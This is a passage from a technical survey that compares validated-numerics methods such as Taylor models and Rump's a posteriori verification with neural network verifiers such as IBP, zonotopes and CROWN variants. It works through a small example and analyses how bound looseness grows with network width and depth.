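| Lohner's QR | tight | tight | tight |
| Taylor model alone | ±4 × 10²² | ±8 × 10³⁶ | ±9 × 10⁴³ |
| Taylor model, shrink wrapping | ±2 × 10¹¹¹ | tight | ±2 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| Taylor model, QR | tight | tight | tight |

These results support Neumaier. On linear problems, the version with QR axes was the only Taylor model that passed all three tests, and Lohner's simpler method passed them as well. (Neher and colleagues could not explain why the plain Taylor model failed on pure contraction.)

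Shrink wrapping also had a soundness problem. Bünger (2017), in *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited*, gives counterexamples to the theorem behind it. In one of them, the original set contains the point (1, 0.25), but the set that is supposed to contain it reaches only y = 0.14 at x = 1. Bünger repairs the method by stretching the polynomial's input domain instead of its output, and notes that no one has fully explained why shrink wrapping works so well.

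Taylor models have an advantage on nonlinear problems because the sets they use to enclose solutions can be curved. For the equations u′ = v, v′ = u², with starting values uncertain by ±0.05, AWA stopped at time 3.75, while Berz and Makino's program, COSY, reached at least time 6. Both used QR axes and expansions of order 18. On an asteroid's orbit, Neumaier reports that Makino's tuned version overestimated about 1,000 times less per revolution than AWA but took about 60 times as long. *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) still states that Taylor models avoid wrapping "to very high order". That is accurate for the initial set, but the remainder needs separate treatment.

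### Checking afterwards

James Wilkinson, a pioneer of error analysis, advised leaving interval arithmetic as late as possible, so that it becomes "an a posteriori weapon". For a linear system Ax = b, a program can follow this advice in three steps:

1. In ordinary arithmetic, compute an approximate inverse R of A and an approximate solution x̃. Neither needs a guarantee.
2. With guaranteed rounding, bound the matrix I − RA, which would be zero if R were the exact inverse. If its norm is below 1, A must be invertible. Otherwise some nonzero vector z would satisfy Az = 0, so that (I − RA)z = z, and a matrix with norm below 1 cannot leave a nonzero vector unchanged.
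3. Bound the error e of the approximate solution. It satisfies e = R(b − Ax̃) + (I − RA)e, and therefore

‖e‖ ≤ ‖R(b − Ax̃)‖ / (1 − ‖I − RA‖).

For the single equation 3x = 1, with R = 0.33 and x̃ = 0.33, I − RA is 0.01 and R(b − Ax̃) is 0.0033. The error is therefore at most 0.0033/(1 − 0.01) = 1/300, which is exactly the distance from 0.33 to 1/3.

Rudolf Krawczyk's version of the test uses boxes instead of norms. It requires a box X such that R(b − Ax̃) + (I − RA)X lies strictly inside X. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, X then contains the error of the approximate solution x̃. Krawczyk used the formula in 1969 to refine known enclosures. In 1980, Rump added a way to find such a box and the idea of enclosing the error rather than the solution itself.

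Intervals overestimate here as well, but only in the term (I − RA)X, the product of two small quantities, and the overestimate does not compound from row to row. For a system of 500 random equations, Rump's program enclosed the solution to within about 10⁻¹¹. This took 51 seconds on a 120 MHz laptop, compared with 8 seconds for an ordinary solution without a guarantee.

For very large sparse systems, in which most coefficients are zero, an approximate inverse would take up too much memory. Rump instead proves a lower bound on the matrix's smallest singular value, which measures how far the matrix is from having no inverse. The method solved one banded test system with 100,000 unknowns and a condition number of 63,000 to a relative error of 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. On another system, it succeeded with 20,000 unknowns but failed with 50,000, where the condition number was 10¹⁸. The method is thus limited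 by the sensitivity of the equations, which the condition number measures and which also limits ordinary solvers.

The same test works for nonlinear equations if an interval matrix containing all slopes near x̃ replaces A. Rump used a sparse version to verify a solution of a system of 32,385 equations that approximates a differential equation on a grid. But the guarantee covers only the grid equations. In another case, Rump verified an asymmetric solution of such a system, although the original differential equation is known from theory to have only a symmetric solution.

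### Computer-assisted proofs

Warwick Tucker's 1999 proof that the Lorenz attractor exists combined set propagation with a careful choice of what to propagate. The Lorenz equations have only three variables, and Tucker reduced the problem to a two-dimensional map by placing a plane across the flow and enclosing the points where trajectories return to it. The program followed small rectangles and split those that became too large. Trajectories can linger near the origin for arbitrarily long times, so Tucker changed coordinates there and used estimates derived by hand instead of step-by-step integration. With the standard parameters, the flow also shrinks every volume by a factor of more than 800,000 per unit of time, and Neumaier credits such shrinkage with offsetting wrapping in this system.

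The Euler equations for an ideal fluid are a far larger problem, because the unknown is a velocity field, which has infinitely many degrees of freedom. In work that appeared from 2022, Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou proved that a smooth flow next to a wall can develop a singularity in finite time. They rescaled space and time so that the growing singularity became an almost steady profile, and computed an approximate profile numerically. They then bounded how far it was from satisfying the equations, and proved that small deviations from it die out. An exact solution must therefore lie nearby. The proof resembles the linear test in combining a small residual with a contraction, but Chen and Hou had to choose how to measure deviations so that they could prove the contraction.

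Taylor models are still used for such work. *A constructive computer-assisted existence proof for a Calabi–Yau metric* (2026) runs them on graphics processors at two or three times the usual precision to bound errors on a surface with two complex dimensions.

No single property explains all these successes. Tucker's problem had few dimensions and strong contraction. Rump's large linear systems had many dimensions, but their coefficients were exact or nearly so. Chen and Hou's problem had infinitely many dimensions, and they relied on a formulation designed for the proof. Lohner's method also depends on narrow inputs. Neumaier cites a proof by Eijgenraam that, in exact arithmetic and under natural conditions, a similar algorithm can enclose trajectories for any length of time if the starting set is small enough for that time.

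### A solution near a point and a bound over a region

Checking an approximate solution after computing it can prove that the equation has an exact solution nearby. But one approximate answer is not enough to prove robustness, because robustness is a claim about every image in a box.

The bounds for Rump's 500 equations widened from about 10⁻¹¹ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ when the data became a region, with each coefficient allowed to vary by 10⁻¹⁰. Because every component of the true solution is 1, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ is also roughly the amount this uncertainty contributes to the norm of I − RA. That contribution grows in proportion to the tolerance, so the norm would reach 1, and the test would fail, at a tolerance of about 4 × 10⁻⁵.

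Rump also points out that these methods can prove only statements that remain true under small changes. They can prove that a matrix is invertible but not that it is singular, because an arbitrarily small change can make a singular matrix invertible. For a network, the corresponding requirement is a margin bounded away from zero.

### Five predictions for neural networks

The following predictions are inferences from the classical record. None of the works above states them about neural networks in this form.

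1. Bounds that re-enclose the set in a box at every layer will widen exponentially with depth, unless the layers contract. It is not enough for the true function to contract. The layers have to do so even after absolute values have replaced the weights, or the activation functions have to remove the excess.

2. Methods that track linear correlations will remove the excess that comes from linear layers but leave the part that comes from the activation functions. That remainder will still pass through all later layers, and the work needed to track it will grow with the number of unstable neurons.

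3. Verification will succeed on small input regions, because the remainder shrinks faster than the region. ReLU needs a slightly different argument from smooth functions. The slack at one unstable neuron shrinks only in proportion to its input interval, but the number of unstable neurons also falls. If both fall in proportion to the region, the total slack falls with its square.

4. Splitting the problem into cases will rescue only networks with few effective dimensions. These could be inputs or unstable neurons, as long as only a few of them matter to the property. Otherwise the number of cases will grow exponentially.

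5. Checking afterwards and reformulating the problem will scale better than propagating ranges through a network that nobody designed for verification. Reformulating could mean proving a narrower property, or training the network so that simple bounds stay tight. If range propagation alone could give useful bounds for ordinarily trained networks of any size, this prediction would be wrong.

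## How do neural network verifiers propagate bounds?

Most of the methods in neural network verifiers have a close relative in validated numerics, often under another name. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is large enough to compare them. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], the hidden neurons receive

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂,

and the output is

z = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂).

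If both neurons are on, z is 2x₁. If only one is on, z equals that neuron's input, and if both are off, z is zero. None of these values can exceed 2, and z reaches both 0 and 2, so its true range is [0, 2].

### IBP: plain interval evaluation

The weight matrix of the hidden layer has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Every entry of |W| is therefore 1, and the input radii (1, 1) become (2, 2). IBP computes:

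- h₁ and h₂ each lie in [−2, 2].
- ReLU(h₁) and ReLU(h₂) each lie in [0, 2].
- z lies in [0, 4].

The bounds in the first two lines are exact for each neuron taken alone. The excess comes from the dependency problem: the final addition ignores that h₁ and h₂ both depend on x₂. For z to be 4, h₁ and h₂ would both have to be 2, but h₁ is 2 only if x₂ = 1, and h₂ is 2 only if x₂ = −1.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, avoid one such loss at the end of the network. To bound the margin between two outputs, they merge the subtraction into the last weight matrix instead of bounding each output separately and then subtracting. Weights can then cancel before the program takes absolute values.

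### Zonotopes: affine arithmetic

A zonotope verifier starts with x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so h₁ = ε₁ + ε₂ and h₂ = ε₁ − ε₂. For an unstable neuron with input bounds l < 0 < u, the standard relaxation is a strip between two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l). The program writes

ReLU(h) = λh + μ + με, with μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

where ε is a new error term for that neuron. With l = −2 and u = 2, both λ and μ are 0.5:

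- ReLU(h₁) = 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5 + 0.5ε₃
- ReLU(h₂) = 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5 + 0.5ε₄
- z = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄, which lies in [−1, 3].

The ε₂ terms cancel, which removes the conflict over x₂ that loosened the IBP bounds. The remaining input terms, 1 + ε₁, have exactly the true range. All of the excess comes from ε₃ and ε₄, which represent the slack in the two relaxations, consistent with the second of the five predictions.

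The lower limit of −1 is nevertheless worse than IBP's 0. A ReLU is never negative, but the lower edge of the strip is h/2, which is negative whenever h is. A program can run both methods and keep the better limit on each side, which gives [0, 3].

Krukowski and colleagues also adapted doubleton arithmetic, a version of Lohner's moving frame, to neural networks. It too is exact on linear layers, and its bounds were about as wide as those of affine arithmetic. But it multiplies large dense matrices, which made it orders of magnitude slower on large networks, so they recommend affine arithmetic.

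### CROWN and DeepPoly: linear bounds carried back to the input

Affine arithmetic works forwards from the inputs. CROWN, the method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, works backwards from the output. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, treat it as equivalent to another widely used method, DeepPoly. Its nearest classical relative is again affine arithmetic, but CROWN uses separate linear functions for the lower and upper bounds, and they need not be parallel. For an unstable neuron,

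αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it below the graph.

To find a lower limit for the output, the program proceeds as follows:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. Replace each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its upper line.
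2. The result is linear in the inputs to those neurons. Replace each of these inputs with its formula in terms of the layer before, which is exact.
3. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain. This leaves a linear function with coefficients A₁, A₂, … and a constant b.
4. Take the minimum of that function over the input box. If the box has centre x₀ and radius ε, the minimum is Ax₀ + b − ε(|A₁| + |A₂| + …).

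For an upper limit, the program swaps the roles of the two lines and takes a maximum. IBP takes the absolute value of every weight matrix. CROWN does so only once, in step 4, after any cancellation between positive and negative weights.

In the example, the chord is 0.5h + 1, so

z ≤ (0.5h₁ + 1) + (0.5h₂ + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

For the lower line, Zhang and colleagues use α = 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and α = 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the two lines. Here u and |l| are equal, so α = 1 and

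z ≥ h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ ≥ −2.

This is worse than the zonotope's −1. The bound is loose even without the tie between u and |l|. If we add 0.1 to both h₁ and h₂, the rule still selects α = 1 and gives a lower limit of −1.8, while the true minimum is still 0. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes DeepPoly as more precise than zonotopes on neural networks, but this example shows that this is not true for every bound. The slope that minimizes the relaxation's area at one neuron may give a loose bound on the output.

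The freedom to use different slopes does help on larger networks. Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN, gave both lines the slope u/(u − l), which produces the same strip that the zonotope uses. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists the two methods as a pair. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin on a network that classifies small colour photographs, with seven layers of 1,024 neurons. CROWN increased the average perturbation size ε that they could certify from 0.00134 to 0.00169, an improvement of 26%.

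### α-CROWN: optimised slopes

Since every α between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, a program can search for the values that give the tightest one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, do this by gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure that trains networks. If L(x, α) is the linear lower bound that CROWN computes with slopes α, the aim is to find

max over α of (min over x of L(x, α)).

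The bound is correct wherever the search stops, even at a poor solution. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* therefore treats DeepPoly as α-CROWN with zero optimisation steps.

In the example, the lower bound is

α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ = (α₁ + α₂)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂.

Its minimum over the box is −(α₁ + α₂) − |α₁ − α₂|, or −2 times the larger slope. The search starts at CROWN's lower limit of −2 and lowers both slopes to 0, which raises the limit to its exact value, 0. The upper limit stays at 3 because it does not depend on α. (It would if an output weight were negative, since the upper bound would then use that neuron's lower line.) α-CROWN therefore gives [0, 3].

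The remaining excess comes from the chords. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both ReLUs output 1, but each chord allows 1.5.

Linear programming gives the same answer here. It can impose both lower lines at once, ReLU(h) ≥ 0 and ReLU(h) ≥ h, along with the chord, which makes the relaxation a triangle. Xu and colleagues note that the best slopes can give the same bound as the linear program if both methods start from the same bounds on the intermediate neurons. CROWN also runs well on graphics processors (GPUs), while linear programming solvers are hard to run in parallel.

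### Why bounds on intermediate neurons matter

Both lines in the relaxation of a ReLU depend on the input bounds l and u, so a verifier has to bound a neuron's input before it can relax the neuron. The gap between the chord and the true ReLU is largest at h = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). This gap is 1 for input bounds of [−2, 2] and 2 for [−4, 4]. Loose bounds in one layer therefore loosen that layer's relaxation, which loosens the bounds in every later layer.

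Suppose the example network has one more neuron, which computes ReLU(z − 3). Since z never exceeds 2, this neuron is always off. If the verifier takes the range of z from IBP, the neuron's input lies in [−3, 1], so the neuron appears unstable. Its chord is ((z − 3) + 3)/4 = z/4, and a CROWN pass from the new output gives z/4 ≤ (x₁ + 2)/4 ≤ 0.75. If the verifier instead runs CROWN on z first, it gets z ≤ 3, so the neuron's input is at most 0 and its output is exactly 0. Both cases use the same final backward pass and differ only in the intermediate bound on z.

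Full CROWN therefore runs a separate backward pass for each layer that feeds activation functions, starting near the input. Luna, a program by LeCates and Wu, first runs IBP through the whole network to find the unstable neurons. It then skips the backward pass wherever IBP is exact, as it is for h₁ and h₂. CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation, uses IBP for all intermediate bounds and runs only the final backward pass.

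In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured the effect of this kind of shortcut, replacing CROWN's intermediate bounds with IBP's inside parts of the network to divide the work between two GPUs. They tested networks with 256 neurons per layer that classify handwritten digits. On the smallest network, whose divided part contained no intermediate ReLU, the output bounds changed by less than 10⁻⁷. They changed by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six.

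Optimising the slopes can also tighten the intermediate bounds, because these come from CROWN passes with slopes of their own. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN could therefore give tighter bounds than a linear program, which has to keep l and u fixed because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. In their illustration, the linear program at first gave a much tighter bound than CROWN with its default slopes, but α-CROWN soon gave a tighter one. A new linear program that used the improved intermediate bounds gave a slightly tighter bound still.

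The search can also loosen an intermediate bound if this improves the output at that step, which may make more neurons unstable later. Luna prevents this by keeping the tightest bound found so far for each neuron. Luna and auto_LiRPA, the library behind the leading verifiers, both implement α-CROWN, but LeCates and Wu attribute differences between them to such choices. On one set of benchmark networks that approximate controllers, Luna's bounds had an average width of 43, compared with 48 for auto_LiRPA. On most of the other sets, the widths were equal or nearly equal.

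### Polynomial zonotopes: close to Taylor models

A curve can fit the bend in a ReLU better than a straight line can. Like Taylor models, polynomial zonotopes use curves, but they can carry the approximation error forward as further error terms instead of keeping it as an interval.

On [−2, 2], the quadratic h/2 + h²/4 lies close below ReLU(h). The difference is |h|(2 − |h|)/4, which is zero at −2, 0 and 2 and never exceeds 0.25. The slack is therefore a quarter as high as the zonotope's strip. Adding the two neurons gives

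z = (h₁ + h₂)/2 + (h₁² + h₂²)/4 + [0, 0.5] = x₁ + (x₁² + x₂²)/2 + [0, 0.5].

The polynomial part ranges from −0.5, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0, to 2, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = ±1. The enclosure is therefore [−0.5, 2.5], and its upper limit is tighter than α-CROWN's 3.

This result required finding the exact range of a quadratic over a box, which is easy with two variables but NP-hard in general. A faster method replaces each square with 0.5 + 0.5ε, with a new error term ε for each square. This turns the set back into an ordinary zonotope and gives the bounds [−1, 2.5].

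Depth also causes difficulty, because applying a quadratic at every layer doubles the degree, which would reach 1,024 after ten layers. As with Taylor models, the number of coefficients soon becomes unmanageable, so programs have to discard terms and add their possible size to the error, which loses some of the tightness gained by using curves.

Zhang and colleagues tried a quadratic version of CROWN, which had the same optimisation problem. They restricted which bounds could curve so that the final step became a convex problem, which standard methods solve efficiently. For an upper limit, a neuron with a positive output weight must then keep its straight upper line. Both weights in the example are positive, so this method would still give 3.

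### Branch and bound with β-CROWN: subdivision

Numerical analysts tighten a loose bound by cutting up the input region. Network verifiers can do that too, but they often split on neurons instead. They treat "this neuron is on" and "this neuron is off" as two separate problems, in each of which the neuron is linear and needs no relaxation. With both hidden neurons split, the example has four cases:

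| h₁ | h₂ | z | Upper limit | Lower limit without the split conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 | −2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | −2 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 | −2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest upper bound is 2, which is exact. Splitting only one neuron would not have helped, because with h₁ on and h₂ still relaxed, the upper bound is h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 1, which reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1.

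Splitting an input helps sooner. Dividing the region at x₁ = 0 gives α-CROWN upper limits of 2.67 and 1.33 for the two halves, so the overall limit falls from 3 to 2.67. But input splitting never quite reaches the exact answer of 2. In a small square with sides of length r at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, h₂ still ranges from −r to r, so its neuron remains unstable and the upper limit is 2 + r/2. Splitting the neurons reaches the exact answer in finitely many steps because a ReLU network is linear once every neuron's state is fixed. Most image networks also have too many inputs for input splitting to be practical.

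The lower limits in the table are worse than the 0 that α-CROWN found without any splitting. The first case assumes h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0. Adding these conditions gives 2x₁ ≥ 0, so z cannot be negative. Ordinary CROWN uses the conditions only to remove the relaxations, and then minimises 2x₁ over the whole box, including points outside this case. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with such bounds can therefore fail to decide a property even after splitting every neuron. Their program called a linear programming solver when this happened.

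β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Beta-CROWN*, builds the conditions into the bound. In a case where h ≥ 0, subtracting βh with β ≥ 0 can only lower the function, so the minimum of the new function is still a valid lower limit. With both neurons on, the function to minimise becomes

2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂).

With β₁ = β₂ = 1, everything cancels and the lower limit is 0. For the cases with one neuron on, setting that neuron's β to 1 also gives 0, so the four cases together give the true range, [0, 2]. The program searches for β by gradient ascent, as it does for α, and any non-negative value gives a correct bound. (For a neuron that is off, it adds βh instead.)

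With U unstable neurons there are up to 2ᵁ cases. Verifiers try to avoid most of them by splitting first on the neurons that seem likely to improve the bound most, and by dropping each case as soon as its bound proves the property. Bounds therefore need to be fast to compute as well as tight. Xu and colleagues compared α-CROWN with an older verifier that used the same basic rule for selecting neurons but bounded each case by linear programming. On the easiest problems for a small image classifier, α-CROWN examined an average of 2,589 cases, compared with 585 for the older verifier, but took an average of 12 seconds instead of 523. On a deeper network, the share of problems with neither a proof nor a counterexample after an hour fell from 54% to 1.6%.

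### Time and memory

For a fully connected network with n layers of N neurons each and about N inputs, an ordinary run takes about nN² multiplications, and IBP takes about twice as many.

CROWN takes far more multiplications than an ordinary run of the network, almost all of them for intermediate bounds. To bound the N neurons in layer k, it carries N linear functions back through about k layers. Each step multiplies two N × N matrices, which takes N³ multiplications. Over all n layers this adds up to about n²N³/2, which matches the n²N³ growth that Zhang and colleagues give. With ten layers of 1,000 neurons, that is 5 × 10¹⁰ multiplications, or 5,000 times as many as in an ordinary run. Doubling the width multiplies the total by eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by four.

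In the table, U is again the number of unstable neurons, p is the number of terms the program keeps for each neuron, and T is the number of optimisation steps. The table omits constant factors, and its memory figures exclude the weights.

| Method | Bounds on z | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | [0, 4] | nN² | N |
| Zonotope | [−1, 3] | nN²(N + U) | N(N + U) |
| CROWN | [−2, 3] | n²N³ | N² + nN |
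| α-CROWN | [0, 3] | Tn²N³ | up to n²N² |
| Polynomial zonotope | [−0.5, 2.5] | at least nN²p | Np |
| β-CROWN, all neurons split | [0, 2] | up to 2ᵁ times α-CROWN | grows with the number of cases handled at once |

If a fixed share of neurons is unstable, U grows in proportion to nN, and propagating a zonotope takes about as long as running CROWN. α-CROWN needs more memory because computing gradients normally requires storing the matrices from every backward pass.

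These figures assume that every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, each neuron depends on only a small window of the layer before. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, store and multiply only the coefficients inside that window, which widens slowly as the program moves back through the layers. They also skip calculations that would not improve the result. Their GPU version of DeepPoly took 34.5 milliseconds to prove robustness for a network with 34 layers and about a million neurons. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that DeepPoly took around 40 hours to analyse one image on an 18-layer network. The networks and machines differed, so the ratio does not measure any single improvement, but it shows how much the implementation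 can matter.

Bound propagation takes longer with optimised slopes but is still practical for networks of moderate size. LeCates and Wu ran 20 optimisation steps on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. On one GPU, Luna took 13 seconds per problem on average and auto_LiRPA took 25.

A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. The weights took up about 4 gigabytes, but running CROWN on a batch of 2,048 inputs took nearly 27 gigabytes. Splitting both the weights and CROWN's coefficients between two GPUs halved the memory each one needed. Splitting only the weights kept the bounds exactly the same but reduced peak memory by only 34 to 39% on wide networks.

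When Vorobyov and Ilyushin added branch and bound, the slopes α took up the most memory. Each backward pass can have its own slope for every unstable neuron it crosses, and a GPU that processes many cases at once has to store a set of slopes for each case. They conclude that future multi-GPU work should focus on these slopes rather than the weights.

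## How does looseness grow with a network's width and depth?

In a network with random weights, each extra layer multiplies IBP's looseness by roughly the square root of the layer's width. Methods that track linear relations avoid this growth, but their relaxations of unstable neurons can still make looseness grow exponentially, though more slowly. These results test the first two of the five predictions, which are that re-boxing at every layer widens bounds exponentially with depth and that tracking correlations leaves only the looseness from the activation functions.

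### Random orthogonal layers

The square that turns by 45 degrees is a two-dimensional case of a more general result. Krukowski and colleagues consider an input box with radius 1 in every coordinate, which passes through k linear layers of n neurons each. The weight matrices are independent random orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles, so the true set keeps its size and shape throughout.

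IBP multiplies the radii by |W|, so a neuron's new radius is the sum of the absolute values in its row of W. Each row is a random vector of length 1. Its n squared entries add up to 1, and for large n the average absolute value of an entry is about √(2/(πn)). Adding n of them gives

n · √(2/(πn)) = √(2n/π).

This sum hardly varies from row to row (its standard deviation is about 0.2), so the new box is again nearly a cube, and the same calculation applies to the next layer. (The paper gives the variance as 1 + 1/π; it should be 1 − 3/π, which doesn't affect the result.) After k layers, IBP's box has a radius of about (√(2n/π))ᵏ. The tightest box has a radius of only √(2n/π), because the product of k random orthogonal matrices is also a random orthogonal matrix, so it widens the box only as much as one layer does.

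For n = 768, a common width in small language models, the factor is about 22. Twelve layers widen IBP's box by a factor of 22¹², or about 10¹⁶, while the tightest box is 22 times wider than the input. IBP's box is therefore about 6 × 10¹⁴ times too wide. An input uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the rounding error of double precision, would give output intervals with a radius of about 1. Doubling the width of all twelve layers would make IBP's box another 64 times wider, and adding a thirteenth layer would make it 22 times wider.

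The theorem assumes that the layers are linear, square, orthogonal and independent, with no ReLUs. Orthogonal matrices are a reasonable model of a network before training, but training changes the weights and makes the layers depend on one another. The theorem still shows that re-boxing alone can produce this growth, because no other step in the calculation loses information.

*Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) identified the wrapping effect as a problem for IBP and trained networks to keep the box small at each layer. Krukowski and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe the effect as previously unexplored in neural networks.

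### Propagation tightness

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao and colleagues study the same loss in networks that need not be orthogonal. They define propagation tightness, τ, as the radius of the tightest output box divided by the radius of IBP's box. A tightness of 1 means IBP's box is exact, and 0.01 means it is 100 times too wide.

For two linear layers with Gaussian random weights and d neurons between them, they prove that

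τ = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π/(2d)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula has a simple explanation. Each input reaches each output along d paths, one through every hidden neuron. The true effect of the input is the sum of the path weights, and because their signs are random, most of them cancel and the sum grows like √d. IBP adds the absolute values of the path weights, so its sum grows like d. With 500 hidden neurons, τ is 0.056, and IBP's box is 18 times too wide. With 768 it is 22 times too wide, the same factor that the orthogonal theorem gives for each layer after the first.

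For L layers, τ is provably at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. IBP is therefore at least 10⁸ times too loose for twelve layers of 768 neurons. This bound is much weaker than the estimate for orthogonal layers because its exponent is only about half the number of layers, but it still implies that looseness grows exponentially with depth. Scaling the weights doesn't reduce the looseness because it changes both radii by the same factor.

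ReLUs tighten the bounds a little because about half of the neurons in a random network are off, which leaves half as many paths. Mao and colleagues prove that this raises the tightness of a wide two-layer network by a factor of √2, or about 1.414. Simulations gave 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one. If the same correction applied at every layer, the looseness factor for 768 neurons would fall from 22 to 16.

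One way to measure τ in trained ReLU networks is to hold each neuron's state fixed and shrink the input box towards a point. This leaves out any effect of unstable neurons, but on a small network for handwritten digits it agreed with exact calculations to within 0.5% for ε up to 0.05, and to within 2.2% at 0.1.

Ordinary adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images chosen to fool it, hardly changed tightness. A four-layer image classifier trained this way had τ = 0.001, so IBP's box was about 1,000 times too wide. Training the same architecture to minimise its IBP bounds raised τ to 0.80 but lowered accuracy from 81% to 63%.

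The signs of the weights explain this. On a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact only if, for each input and output, all paths between them have the same sign. If no weight in either layer or in the combined matrix is zero, this leaves only 2d − 1 of the combined matrix's d² signs free to vary. For d = 768, that is 1,535 signs out of 589,824.

IBP training also changes how tightness depends on depth. Mao and colleagues used it to train networks with 3 to 13 layers. Tightness fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose again, while accuracy on the training images peaked at seven. When they increased the width from half to 16 times the standard size, tightness declined gradually and accuracy kept improving. Random weights therefore produce an exponential loss of tightness with depth, but training can prevent it, an exception that the first prediction allowed for.

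### Loose intermediate bounds in CROWN

CROWN multiplies the layers together before taking absolute values, so it avoids this kind of growth in its final backward pass. It still needs intermediate bounds, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced these with IBP bounds inside the parts of a network that they split between two GPUs. The table gives the largest resulting change in the output bounds for ε = 0.02 and 256 neurons per layer.

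| Network | Change in lower bound | Change in upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, their own | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 layers, competition benchmark | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 layers, their own | 2.51 | 2.49 |
| 4 layers, competition benchmark | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| 6 layers, competition benchmark | 792 | 750 |

Each comparison uses the same weights, input region and kind of final pass, so apart from rounding, the change comes entirely from the intermediate bounds. In a classifier whose margins are typically a few units, a change of 750 would make the bounds vacuous, even though the final pass still tracks linear relations.

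The experiment compares its results with ordinary CROWN, not with the true range, so it does not measure CROWN's own looseness. The paper also gives no output widths, so the changes cannot be converted to ratios. Depth was not the only thing that varied, because each row is a different network and deeper networks had more divided parts.

Between the four-layer and six-layer benchmarks, the change in the lower bound grew 140-fold, or about 12-fold per layer. The orthogonal theorem gives a factor of 12.8 for layers of 256 neurons. The agreement is suggestive but may be a coincidence, and two networks are too few to establish a rate.

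CROWN-IBP makes the same substitution throughout the network, so its running time is proportional to depth instead of depth squared. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports that in practice CROWN-IBP's bounds are tighter than IBP's but looser than DeepPoly's.

### What drives growth once linear layers are exact

Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, gives a limit on the remaining looseness. It applies to relaxations that enclose each ReLU between two parallel lines, as zonotopes and Fast-Lin do. For one output, the computed limit differs from the true one by at most

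Σₖ |Mₖ| sₖ,

where the sum runs over the layers. Here sₖ lists the heights of the strips at layer k, which are −ul/(u − l) for unstable neurons and zero for stable ones. Mₖ is the row of weights that connects layer k to the output, after every later ReLU has been replaced by its linear slope. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) describes the relaxed neurons as extra adversaries. An attacker may choose not only the input but also, at each unstable neuron, any point in the strip, and the rest of the network then acts on that choice linearly.

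Looseness therefore depends on how many neurons are unstable, how tall their strips are, and how strongly the later layers amplify them. The amplification need not grow with depth, because |Mₖ| takes the absolute value after multiplying the later layers together, so positive and negative paths can cancel. With random orthogonal layers, the entries of |Mₖ| add up to at most about √(2n/π), however many layers follow. If the strips had fixed heights, looseness would grow only in proportion to depth.

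The heights are not fixed, however, because wider bounds on a neuron's input make its strip taller. A rough estimate shows when this becomes a feedback loop. Suppose that every neuron in a layer has an input interval of radius r, that a share p of the neurons are unstable, and that the centres of their intervals lie evenly between −r and r. An unstable neuron with centre c adds an error term of size (r² − c²)/(4r), which averages r/6. After the next random orthogonal layer, these new terms alone give each neuron an interval of radius

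p · √(2n/π) · r/6.

If this exceeds r, the slack from one layer widens the next layer's intervals, and the growth continues from layer to layer. For n = 768, the threshold is p = 27%. Networks usually start training with weights about √2 times larger, to make up for the signal that ReLUs remove, and this lowers the threshold to 19%. The threshold also falls as networks get wider, to about 7.5% with 10,000 neurons per layer and the original weights.

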